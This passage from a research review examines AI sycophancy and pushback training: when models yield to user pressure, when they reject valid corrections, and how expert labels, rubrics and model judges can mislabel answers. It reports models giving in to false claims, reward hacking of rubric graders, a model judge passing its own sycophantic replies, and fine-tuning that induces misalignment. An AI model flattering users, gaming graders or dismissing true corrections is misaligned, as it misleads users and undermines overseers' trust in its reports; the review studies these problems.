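| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Both (PBT) | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Models trained only to resist pushback almost stopped accepting corrections. Similarly, models given Beigi and colleagues' anti-sycophancy fine-tuning accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of valid corrections. PBT improved both resistance to pushback and acceptance of corrections. On a separate set of trivia questions, asking "Are you sure?" lowered the untrained model's accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1%, and PBT eliminated this drop.

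Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how a smaller PBT model decided when to switch. They could predict its choice about 96% of the time from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one. It went with whichever answer it found more plausible. This rule is sensible where the answers the model finds plausible tend to be true, as they evidently were on trivia. In a field the model knows poorly, it could choose a false answer because it is familiar.

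The 2026 results qualify the claim that models can learn both behaviors together. Ma and colleagues' joint training often improved both, but not reliably across models and kinds of question. Part of the difference could come from the data, because they didn't use equal numbers of pairs about holding and updating. Llama-3.1-8B trained on 336 pairs about holding and 875 about updating, which might help explain why it gave in more in math. But Qwen3-8B trained on more pairs about holding (1,006) than about updating (786), and it still gave in more on three of the four question sets.

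### Whether sycophancy is a form of updating

The trade-off would make sense if holding and updating depended on the same parts of a model. Ma and colleagues ranked neurons and attention heads by their influence on each behavior. On TruthfulQA, yielding and updating shared 32 to 45 of their 50 most influential neurons, depending on the model, and 26 to 35 of their top 50 heads. Pressure and evidence also shifted the models' internal states in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84. However, the researchers compared both conditions with a conversation that had no second message, so some of the overlap may reflect how a model handles any follow-up.

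Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models agree with false claims because they give the user's word too much weight as evidence, and that a desire for approval plays a smaller part than most researchers assume. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on exam questions with a suggested answer. The models followed a false suggestion more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy improved.

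The models that deferred least to users also adopted the fewest suggestions from credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from a user and 27% when it came from a credible source, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. The suggestion was correct in half of the questions, so Opus 5's apparent firmness also caused it to miss corrections.

Shapira and colleagues then set to zero 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of two open models, chosen only for their contribution to sycophantic replies. The models deferred to users less, and their reading, factual recall and coding changed little. They also became less likely to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools. This is stronger evidence than overlap alone, because changing one behavior changed the other.

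The overlap is only partial, though. When the researchers chose weights using claims from outside sources instead of users, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. By comparison, repeating the original selection with new examples of sycophancy reproduced 70% to 85% of them. It may therefore be possible to reduce sycophancy toward users without changing how the model responds to outside sources.

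The rival explanation is that preference training rewards agreement because people rate agreeable replies more highly. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. Deference hardly changed. But both versions also told the model that its score depended only on being correct, which may have weakened any tendency to please the user. A model could also learn to agree because people reward agreement, then keep agreeing regardless of who sees the answer.

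The two explanations are compatible. Models may use a general process for taking in new information, while preference training gives the user's word more weight than it deserves. Two findings fit this combined account. Shapira and colleagues found that an unsupported claim swayed models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and Yao and colleagues found that later training makes models yield more in conversation.

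If training models to resist pushback on math works by making them give less weight to whatever users say, the resistance may carry over widely because the process is general. Models would then also be less likely to accept valid corrections in other fields, which would do the most harm where they make the most mistakes.

### The cost of telling a model to be factual

Developers can also reduce sycophancy with instructions instead of training, but Shapira and colleagues found that such instructions made models less responsive to credible sources too. The two effects had a correlation of 0.87 among the frontier models.

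In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 scenarios in which a simulated user presses a model over five messages. They scored sycophancy separately from whether the model responded properly to the user's feelings and choices. An instruction to prioritize accuracy cut the sycophancy rate of all eight models they tested. The rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% of conversations for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

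The models also became colder. In scenarios designed to test emotional support, Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored or misrepresented what the user shared, or overrode the user's choices, in 5.5% of conversations without the factual instruction and 41.8% with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. Such failures matter little when a user disputes a sum, but a frightened patient who disputes a diagnosis may stop listening to a correct model if it ignores their fear.

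One of the scoring rules required models to change their position when the user supplied good evidence. Every model followed this rule, with or without the factual instruction. Because they all passed, the test can't show whether the instruction made models slightly worse at updating, so the result doesn't contradict Shapira and colleagues. Pulipaka and colleagues treat those scenarios mainly as a check that their scoring doesn't count a justified change of mind as sycophancy.

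Much of the decline in how models handle feelings seems avoidable. A third instruction, to be both accurate and proportionately warm, reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate to 24.9%. The four models tested with it handled feelings at least as well as they had without special instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote this instruction with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may work less well elsewhere.

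### Evidence the model cannot verify

A natural rule for all fields is to concede to evidence and not to pressure. In math, the model can often apply this rule on its own by redoing the calculation. In medicine, law and history, the evidence is often something outside the conversation, such as a lab result, a contract or an archived letter, and the model has only the user's account or copy of it.

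Bayes' rule still applies when a user produces a supporting document, but with a different ratio. Suppose users produce one 20 times as often when the model is wrong as when it is right. The probability that the model's answer is right then falls from 95% to 49%, or from 70% to 10%. But if users often misread or forge such documents, the ratio moves back toward that of an ordinary objection, and the model should lower its confidence much less. To apply the rule, the model needs to estimate how trustworthy the evidence is.

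Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, tested how models respond to fake evidence. Four open models that read images answered 400 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. When a model was right, the user objected for up to ten turns, either in words alone or with an image of a fabricated prescription that stated the wrong answer. The scan stayed in the conversation throughout, so the models could compare it with the prescription.

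The same document, a prescription, had opposite effects on different models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave up 45.9% of its right answers when the user insisted without claiming any authority, and 89.6% with the prescription. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the prescription reduced the rate from 60.3% to 48.1%.

In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the forged prescription as evidence while still giving the right answer, but in 40% of these it later switched to the wrong one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched in 77% of its cases and Qwen3-VL-8B in only 11%. A developer who sees a model reject a forgery therefore can't assume it will keep the right answer.

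Ahmed and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-VL-8B did better because the prescription prompted it to re-examine the scan. They cite questions where the model's first answer was wrong and the prescription gave the same wrong answer. The model then switched to the right answer in 70% of cases, compared with 47% when the user agreed in words alone. However, every prescription in the study stated a wrong answer, so the better result could also come from a model that rejects all documents. Such a model would ignore a genuine report from a radiologist.

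Genuine text can also mislead models. For each trivia question, Tran gave four models one sentence retrieved from documents. When the sentence contained the answer, the models corrected between 67% and 76% of the errors that remained after a second attempt. When it didn't, they corrected at most 16%, and one model gave up 70% of its right answers. Checking whether the sentence contained the correct answer could prevent some of this harm, but a check made without access to the correct answer led to few corrections. For recalled facts, a model may need much of the knowledge it lacks to tell good evidence from bad.

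A model that can't verify a document could give a conditional answer. It might tell the warfarin patient that taking the two drugs together usually raises the risk of bleeding, that a doctor who knows about both may have a reason to prescribe them, and that a pharmacist can confirm this before the first dose. Ahmed and colleagues' models could not answer this way, because their instructions required a yes or no and forbade them to suggest a healthcare provider.

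## Expert grades and consensus as substitutes for automatic checks

A developer who doubts that resistance learned on math will carry over to medicine can train on medical conversations instead. Pushback training needs a reference label only when the program compares the model's answers with the right one. If a pharmacist, a guideline or another model can supply that label for the warfarin question, the rest of the procedure can stay the same.

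Training directly on medicine also has the model recall facts and respond to the objections patients make, which math training leaves out. Because the model starts from its real accuracy in medicine, it can learn how much an objection should count there. After Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical pressure, it almost stopped giving up correct medical answers. However, their exam questions came with answer keys. Without a key, the result depends on how well expert grades or consensus can replace it.

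The table shows five substitutes applied to one claim, that ibuprofen is a poor choice for a patient on warfarin, after the user asks "Are you sure?"

| Source of the label | What it can grade | Human work | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pharmacist | The answer, the decision to hold or concede, and the reasons | About 3 minutes per reply | Slips and personal habits |
| Majority of three pharmacists | The same | About 9 minutes per reply | Shared errors, hidden split votes |
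| Official guideline | The answer, and so whether holding was right | Matching questions to recommendations | Out of date, or silent on this patient |
| Expert-written criteria applied by a model | Whatever the criteria mention | Minutes to hours per question, none per reply | Omissions in the list, lenient grading |
| Model judge alone | All three in principle | None | Mistakes a polite concession for a correction |

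### Individual experts and panels

One pharmacist would need about 12,800 hours to check all the exchanges in Abbasloo and Cheng's setup. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid physicians $24 an hour to help produce training data. At that rate, one grader would cost about $307,000 and a panel of three about $922,000.

Single graders are unreliable on borderline cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% agreement overall but only 48% on borderline cases. In another study it cites, pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only about half the time.

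A majority vote helps when graders make mistakes independently. If each of three pharmacists is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. But if they all learned the same outdated rule and each is right only 40% of the time, the majority does even worse, at 35%.

Lyu and colleagues had three physicians choose the better of two replies to each of 7,034 medical questions. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.47. The other 44.8% of labels were decided by a 2 to 1 vote, but a training program that receives only the majority choice treats them the same as unanimous ones. The labels also only compare the two replies, so if both wrongly withdraw the warning about ibuprofen, the physicians still have to choose one, and can only favor the better-written reply.

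### Guidelines and answer keys

A guideline records a panel's judgment in a form that developers can easily reuse. If it advises against combining warfarin and ibuprofen, a developer can use it to grade answers to thousands of versions of a question about taking both, and to determine whether the model should have kept its answer after pushback. The guideline is less useful for grading the model's reasons, or its answers about a patient whose doctor knowingly prescribed both drugs.

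Free-text replies still have to be compared with the official answer. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) used the open model GPT-OSS-120B for this. They took 500 questions and answers from US National Institutes of Health websites and had another model write a false claim about each. A physician checked the claims, and the researchers replaced seven. GPT-OSS-120B then judged whether replies moved toward the false claim. On a sample of 480 exchanges, its judgments agreed with those of human raters with a kappa of 0.866.

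That is strong evidence that a model can grade whether a response holds its position or concedes, provided the grader has a trusted answer and knows which false claim to look for. Bare pushback is harder to grade because the user proposes no alternative, so the model being tested could back away from its answer in many different ways.

Answer keys are the easiest labels to obtain, but some are wrong. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts recheck questions from MMLU, the exam that Çelebi and colleagues used to compare subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of its questions contain errors, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. These figures include unclear questions as well as wrong keys. FutureHouse, a research organization, examined Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by specialists. Its 2025 report, *About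 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/Biology Answers Are Likely Wrong*, estimated that published research directly contradicts the key on about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

Expert labels can also go out of date within a few years. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better than what it had replaced, or was worse. Another 138 (38%) supported the practice, and the rest were inconclusive. The 40% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt and journals favor surprising results.

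Official recommendations change less often. *Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations* (Neuman et al., 2014) followed 619 of the strongest recommendations in US heart guidelines. The next edition kept 80% of them, downgraded or reversed 9% and left out 11%. Labels taken from guidelines therefore need dates. A user who disputes an answer by citing a trial published after the label's date may well be right, and training on the old label would reward the model for dismissing the new evidence.

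### Criteria that experts write and a model applies

Experts can save time by writing down once what a good reply should contain and leaving a model to check each reply against the list. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, works this way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on 5,000 realistic scenarios and about 48,000 criteria, which GPT-4.1 applies. Each criterion carries points, and developers can turn the result into a training reward:

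- Reward = (points for wanted features that are present + points for unwanted features that are absent) ÷ total points

Suppose the physicians' list of criteria for the warfarin question gives 8 points for warning about bleeding, 4 for suggesting the user ask a pharmacist, and 8 for not saying that a few days of ibuprofen is fine. When asked "Are you sure?", the model repeats the warning and the suggestion, but adds that a few days should be fine. It earns 12 of 20 points, or 0.6. If the physicians had left out the last criterion, the same reply would earn 12 of 12, even though the model abandoned its advice. A list can therefore grade whether a model keeps its position only if its writers considered pushback.

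Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft a list for each of their 7,034 questions. One physician suggested changes and another checked them, for up to three rounds. The work took 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about $2.16 per question. Abbasloo and Cheng's exchanges include eight attempts at each question, so they cover at most 32,000 questions. At the same rate, lists for all of them would cost about $69,000, less than a quarter of the cost of having one pharmacist grade every reply.

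The work took 5.4 minutes of physician time per question, so it may have been hurried. If that time includes the three votes on the better reply as well as the reviews, each physician spent less than a minute on each task. By contrast, the experts in *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) spent 10 to 20 hours on each of 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, writing the question and the criteria and grading three responses without help from language models.

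### How far experts and model judges agree

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 physician judgments of whether replies met HealthBench criteria. Most cases had two graders, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases. Much of the 77.5% agreement could be chance, because physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two graders marking that share at random would agree about 65% of the time. This implies a kappa of roughly 0.36.

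*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) covers law and finance. It has 1,100 tasks collected from 182 professionals, and pairs of experts graded responses to 101 of them. The table compares the three studies. Macro-F1, another measure of agreement, gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" judgments and equals 1 when all the judgments match.

| Field | Experts with each other, kappa | Experts with each other, macro-F1 | GPT-4.1 with experts, macro-F1 |
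|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (HealthBench) | About 0.36 | 0.57 to 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Law and finance (PRBench) | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Science and business (ProfBench) | 0.91 | Not reported | At least 0.75 |

The medical figure for GPT-4.1 seems reliable, since an independent check in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) also found 0.71. In medicine and law, GPT-4.1 agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other, so a better judge would have limited room to improve on it. In science and business, experts agree with each other almost perfectly, and GPT-4.1 agrees with them less closely than that.

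The criteria may explain part of the difference. Many ProfBench criteria test whether a report states a particular fact, while most of the HealthBench criteria that Borgohain and Mariathas studied require a judgment about what a reply should do. But differences in wording explained only about 1% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed on a HealthBench case, so the type of criterion can't be the whole explanation.

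Experts agree much more readily that a criterion is reasonable than that a given reply meets it. In Akyürek and colleagues' study, experts accepted 93.9% of one another's criteria, but their agreement when applying them had a kappa of only 0.59. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes a training reward built on the HealthBench criteria that physicians most strongly endorsed, and calls these criteria deterministic and unambiguous. But the 22.5% split rate comes from judgments on those same criteria.

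Scores for whole documents can also hide disagreement about details. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), automated scores for 72 research reports had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.83 with the average ratings of three experts. That is enough to rank reports, but a label for pushback depends on whether a single disputed claim is right.

### A model judge without an expert

A model judge working alone needs only computing time, and it can comment on the answer, the decision to stick with it and the reasons given. But giving in can look like politeness. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors in six subjects, including math, physics and biology. A simulated student stated a common misconception and, after the tutor replied, pressed for agreement by using advanced terms out of context, citing class notes or asking the tutor not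 to say they were wrong.

The same two models judged whether each tutor's second reply gave in. They disagreed on 14.1% of GPT-5.2's replies and 9.3% of Claude's, mostly where a reply mixed empathy, partial concession and correction. Kasneci and Kasneci settled all 530 disagreements themselves and found that the tutor had given in in 520 of them.

As judges, GPT-5.2 flagged 120 replies as sycophantic and Claude flagged 634. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies, so a developer who used it to grade its own training would have rewarded it equally for giving in to pushback and for keeping its answer. GPT-5.2 also passed most of Claude's failures, so a high threshold for flagging sycophancy seems to explain more of its leniency than favoritism does.

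Agreement between the judges doesn't guarantee a correct label either. When Kasneci and Kasneci reread 98 replies the judges had agreed on, they overturned 10 passes. If the judges missed failures at that rate in all the replies they both passed, the tutors gave in about 23% of the time instead of the reported 14%. The sample is small, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower. The estimate also depends on where two people drew the line between tact and giving in.

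Ping and colleagues' judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of the five models they tested, and by its own ratings it gave in least, in under 1% of exchanges. Its close agreement with human raters makes a large bias in its own favor unlikely, but a judge from another developer would have been a useful check.

### Results of training on criteria

Lyu and colleagues used their lists to train Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning. They compared GPT-5.1's draft lists with the versions physicians had edited, and with lists GPT-5.1 generated from 119 general principles drawn from those edits. All scores are percentages, and HealthBench Hard contains the benchmark's most difficult conversations.

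| Criteria used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench, all | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| Drafts by GPT-5.1 | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Edited by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Generated from principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |

Training on criteria improved the model's results on the hardest conversations, and most of that gain came without any editing by physicians. The edits added four points on HealthBench as a whole and seven on medical reasoning, but scores for safety and ethics were 3.6 points lower than with the unedited drafts. The principles worked about as well as the edited lists on HealthBench, which suggests that experts don't need to review every question. None of these tests included pushback, so the results don't show whether the trained model would keep its better answers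 when challenged.

HealthBench also scores replies against lists of criteria, so a model could score higher by learning to satisfy lists. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem by training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with automatically generated criteria. They used either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), and three frontier models then checked the grading.

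With the weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The most common error, about a third of all cases, was giving credit to a reply that contained only one of two things a criterion required. If a criterion requires the model to keep its warning under pushback and not approve a short course of ibuprofen, a grader could similarly credit a reply that does only one of these.

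Better grading didn't solve the problem. In medicine, with the stronger grader, judges preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8% of questions when they used the criteria, but preferred the untrained model's reply on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

Mahmoud and colleagues' likely explanation is that grading criteria mostly reward adding content. About 90% of the points in their lists went to content that should be present, and only 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. In HealthBench, which physicians wrote, the shares were 76% and 23%, so expert-written criteria also favor added content, though less strongly. The judges in this comparison were all models and the researchers ran each setting only once, so physicians would need to confirm the loss of accuracy.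 The result is still a serious concern for pushback training, because a reply can include every required fact and then withdraw the advice in its last sentence.

### Wrong labels and real disagreement

When two experts give different labels, one may have made a mistake, they may have imagined different patients, or the question may have no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared these situations using conversations that physicians had already sorted by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was unclear. They disagreed on only 13.4% where the medicine was unsettled, almost the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

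The figure for unsettled medicine may be low because the physicians were grading replies, and doctors who disagree about a treatment can still agree that a reply should describe the evidence as mixed. Much of the avoidable disagreement seems to come from missing details, such as the patient's dose or other conditions. But the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding details would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

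Some legal disagreements also come from missing details. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their experts to indicate the relevant jurisdiction, partly to make the criteria less subjective. Two lawyers who differ over a contract clause may have different states in mind. But if they still differ when considering the same state, statute and rulings, a majority vote only hides the dispute. If 60% of competent lawyers favor one reading, a panel of three will choose it about 65% of the time, so two panels would give the same question opposite labels in about 46% of cases. Training on such labels would reward or penalize a model for who happened to be on the panel.

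For these questions, developers can reward a fair account of the dispute instead of a verdict. For the statute, the grading criteria could require the reply to give both readings, the text and rulings that support each, and the courts that have adopted each. For the naval race, they could require the main rival explanations of the First World War and the evidence for each. If a user then insists that the naval race caused the war, the model should keep its account of the debate and not endorse a single cause. If the user produces a relevant document, the model should identify which explanation the document supports and how strongly.

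A model could earn the same reward by finding two sides to every question, including whether warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together. The criteria therefore need to penalize invented disputes, and someone has to decide which disputes are real. One test is whether experts still disagree after seeing each other's reasons. In Lyu and colleagues' reviews, both physicians accepted the list of criteria for 75.3% of questions in the first round and for all of them by the third, which suggests they were mostly correcting oversights. But reviewers with only a minute or so per task may also agree just to finish, and the model would then be trained to treat a real dispute as settled.

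## How wrong labels reward a model for defending errors

Expert grades and answer keys let developers train models directly on medicine, but some of those labels are wrong. A wrong label teaches the model a wrong answer, and in pushback training it can also teach the model to reject people who try to correct that answer.

In 2000, for example, American pediatricians advised parents of infants at high risk of allergy to avoid peanuts until age three. A trial published in 2015 found that feeding such infants peanut products early made the allergy much less common, and US guidelines then changed. Suppose a developer trains a model with an answer key written before the trial:

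1. The reference label for a question about these infants is "wait until age three."
2. The model has seen the old advice many times and gives the same answer.
3. The checking program compares the answer with the label and records it as right.
4. The training program therefore instructs a simulated user to argue for a "false" answer. The user argues for giving peanut products early, which is correct.
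5. The model rejects the argument. Its final answer still matches the label, so it earns the reward for holding.

With Abbasloo and Cheng's weights, the model would earn 2.4 for rejecting the truth and 0.5 for accepting it. It would earn the same for rejecting or accepting a real mistake, because the reward depends only on the label.

### How often the reward goes to an error

In this invented example, labels are wrong on 10% of items. When the label is right, the model's first answer is right 70% of the time. When the label is wrong, the model's first answer matches the label 60% of the time and is otherwise correct. The last column shows the same calculation for a model that matches only 10% of the wrong labels.

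| Label | Model's first answer | What earns the reward | Items per 100, 60% shared | Items per 100, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Keeping a right answer | 63 | 63 |
| Right | Wrong | Accepting a true correction | 27 | 27 |
| Wrong | Same error | Defending an error | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Giving up a right answer | 4 | 9 |

When the model shares 60% of the label errors, training rewards it for keeping its answer on 69 items, and on 6 of these (8.7%) that answer is wrong. Users offer a true correction on 33 items, and training penalizes the model for accepting 6 of these corrections (18%). On another 4 items, training rewards the model for giving up a right answer.

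When the model shares only 10% of the label errors, it defends an error on 1 of the 64 items where holding its answer earns the reward (1.6%), and training penalizes 1 of 28 true corrections (3.6%). The labels are wrong equally often in both cases, but these two problems occur six times as often when the model shares more of the errors. When it shares fewer, training rewards it for giving up a right answer on 9 items instead of 4, which teaches it to yield.

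This calculation assumes that the simulated user always argues for the truth when the label is wrong. That is always the case on a yes-or-no question. With four options, a user who randomly picks one of the three labeled false argues for the truth only a third of the time, so the model rejects the truth on 2 of the 69 items. On the other 4, the model still earns a reward for keeping a wrong answer, but the user is arguing for a different wrong answer.

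The problem gets worse as the model improves, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes on correctly labeled items. If it answered 95% of those items correctly, accepting a true correction would earn the reward on only 4.5 items per 100. The 6 shared errors would then account for 57% of all true corrections, so training would punish accepting a true correction more often than reward it.

Test scores may not reveal that a model has learned to defend errors. If the test labels come from the same answer key as the training labels, a model that defends the old peanut advice is scored as keeping a right answer. Its measured yielding rate falls, and its refusal to accept the trial's result never counts as a failure to update rationally.

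### Why experts and models make the same mistakes

A random error in an answer key rarely matches the model's mistake. If a question has four options and the model is wrong 30% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the three wrong options, its answer will match a random wrong label about 10% of the time.

An outdated rule is different because the model learned from the same textbooks and guidelines as doctors, along with the websites and exam questions that repeat them. A correction may appear in one trial report and a few news articles while thousands of older pages give the old advice. In history, too, a popular account of an event may persist in textbooks long after archival research has undermined it.

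Using models to write or check labels adds another source of shared errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic rewards used for reinforcement learning. It cites a finding that the verdicts of nine frontier models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes, because the models' errors are correlated. A label that several models approve may therefore be one the trained model would also have approved.

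### Why correcting for random errors isn't enough

Most experiments on faulty rewards involve no pushback. They show how errors affect ordinary training, which helps us judge whether the damage would average out.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a checker by two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, a right answer earns more than a wrong one by an average of:

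- Reward gap = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

With rates of 10% and 20%, the gap is 0.7. Training still moves in the right direction, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to compensate. The backward correction changes the reward itself:

- Corrected reward = (observed reward − false positive rate) ÷ reward gap

An accepted answer then gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. On average, right answers get exactly 1 and wrong answers get exactly 0, as they would with a perfect checker.

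The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It gives accepted answers a weight of 0.2 and rejected ones −0.8. The weights average zero for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so the model learns by moving away from wrong answers. Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 25.2% on six math benchmarks before training, 41.1% after training with the uncorrected checker and 43.1% with the forward correction.

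Neither method would help with the peanut question. There the checker accepts every reply that repeats the old advice and rejects every reply that gives the new advice, so the reward gap is −1. The backward correction compensates for errors on average but can't reverse the reward on a particular item. It would raise the reward for the old advice from 1 to 1.29 and lower the reward for the new advice from 0 to −0.14, so training would favor the wrong advice even more strongly.

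Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on the format of the answer, and both corrections still worked well. Even for the worst-affected formats, the false positive rate was 20% and the false negative rate 45%, so right answers were still rewarded more often than wrong ones, by 35 percentage points. Right answers don't have this advantage on an item whose label is wrong.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, came closer to testing shared errors. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems labeled with wrong answers that the same model had produced. Before training, they removed 16.4% of an existing set of "wrong" labels because those answers were right. Earlier researchers had used the uncleaned set and concluded that wrong labels did little harm.

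After training on only wrong labels, the model scored 9.0% lower on the MATH-500 benchmark than after training on correct ones. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. Zhu and Kang describe a "confirmation bias loop," in which the model easily earns rewards by repeating its existing mistakes and stops exploring other solutions. When half the labels were wrong, the forward correction and several other methods did about as well as uncorrected training, and all of them scored over 3% lower than training on clean labels did.

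Using random numbers as labels hurt accuracy even more, leaving the model less accurate than before training. This is consistent with the calculation above, which concerns how often a model defends its errors. A model's answer almost never matches a random number, so the model has little chance of being rewarded for defending a wrong answer.

When 10% of labels were wrong, accuracy fell by only 1.5%. A developer who monitored accuracy alone could miss the wrong labels, which penalize 18% of true corrections in the invented example.

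The studies that Gupta and Joshi review show a similar difference between random and systematic errors. With the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that consistently misjudging outputs with a certain property can delay, stall or ruin training, and that the harm is worst when the model can produce the property at will. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python," and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an error-free checker.

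A model can't choose which questions have wrong labels, so those labels are less likely to cause a collapse of this kind. Gupta and Joshi find that errors tied to particular questions either reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. But in pushback training, the mislabeled questions may have something in common. If the labels are wrong mostly where advice has recently changed, a model could learn to resist objections that cite new research. It would unlearn this only if other training items included new research that supported the label.

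### Wrong feedback and disbelieved answers

The experiment most like pushback is in *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). A model attempts each math problem eight times. If all eight attempts fail, GPT-4o explains the mistake and the model tries again, for up to two more rounds. The model learns from the new attempts only when a program confirms that at least one is right.

Li and colleagues then tested the trained models with feedback based on a reversed verdict, so the feedback criticized correct solutions as if they were wrong. The table shows average accuracy on eight math, science and general reasoning benchmarks for models that started from Qwen3-4B. GRPO training used no feedback, while Critique-GRPO, an earlier method, did.

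| Training | No feedback | Reversed verdict | Accurate feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.2% | 58.7% | 64.8% |
| Critique-GRPO | 63.7% | 60.9% | 67.1% |
| MulFeRL | 68.4% | 66.2% | 72.1% |

Reversed verdicts lowered each model's average score by between two and three points. This drop is smaller than in most of the pushback studies, perhaps because the models were prompted to solve the problem again from scratch and use the feedback only as hints. The averages combine right answers lost with wrong answers corrected, so they don't measure how often the models yielded to the false feedback.

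The wrong verdicts appeared only in testing, so these results don't show what happens when a model trains on them. They are relevant to the earlier worry about training that challenges only wrong answers, because MulFeRL gave feedback only after every attempt had failed. Yet reversed verdicts hurt it no more than they hurt GRPO, which had no training with feedback. Asking a model to solve a math problem again may keep it from treating all criticism as proof of an error, but this would help less when the answer is a recalled fact.

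The 4 items per 100 where the model is right and the label is wrong carry a different risk, because training on them rewards the model for stating something it has reason to disbelieve. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of such training, using example answers instead of rewards. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about math, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels from slightly wrong to nonsensical, and then asked it unrelated questions designed to reveal harmful or deceptive tendencies.

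The more strongly the original model had disbelieved the wrong answers, the more often the trained model gave misaligned replies. In math, the rate rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. The trained models stated the wrong answers, but when choosing among options, they still assigned the true answers a higher probability. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

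Their second experiment supports that explanation. They trained models on false versions of 12 recent events, using examples from either a model told simply to assert the false version or a model given a coherent story in which it was true. The examples based on a story led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, apparently because the trained model came to believe the story. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of these datasets, so screening for harmful content wouldn't have revealed the risk.

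This is only an analogy for pushback training, since the experiments included neither objections nor reinforcement learning. Expert mistakes are also usually plausible, which puts them near the mild end of the scale. If the analogy holds, it applies to labels that conflict with what the model has learned. When the model has learned the same error, there is no such conflict, so this warning sign would be missing where training rewards the model for defending errors.

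### Graders who can be persuaded

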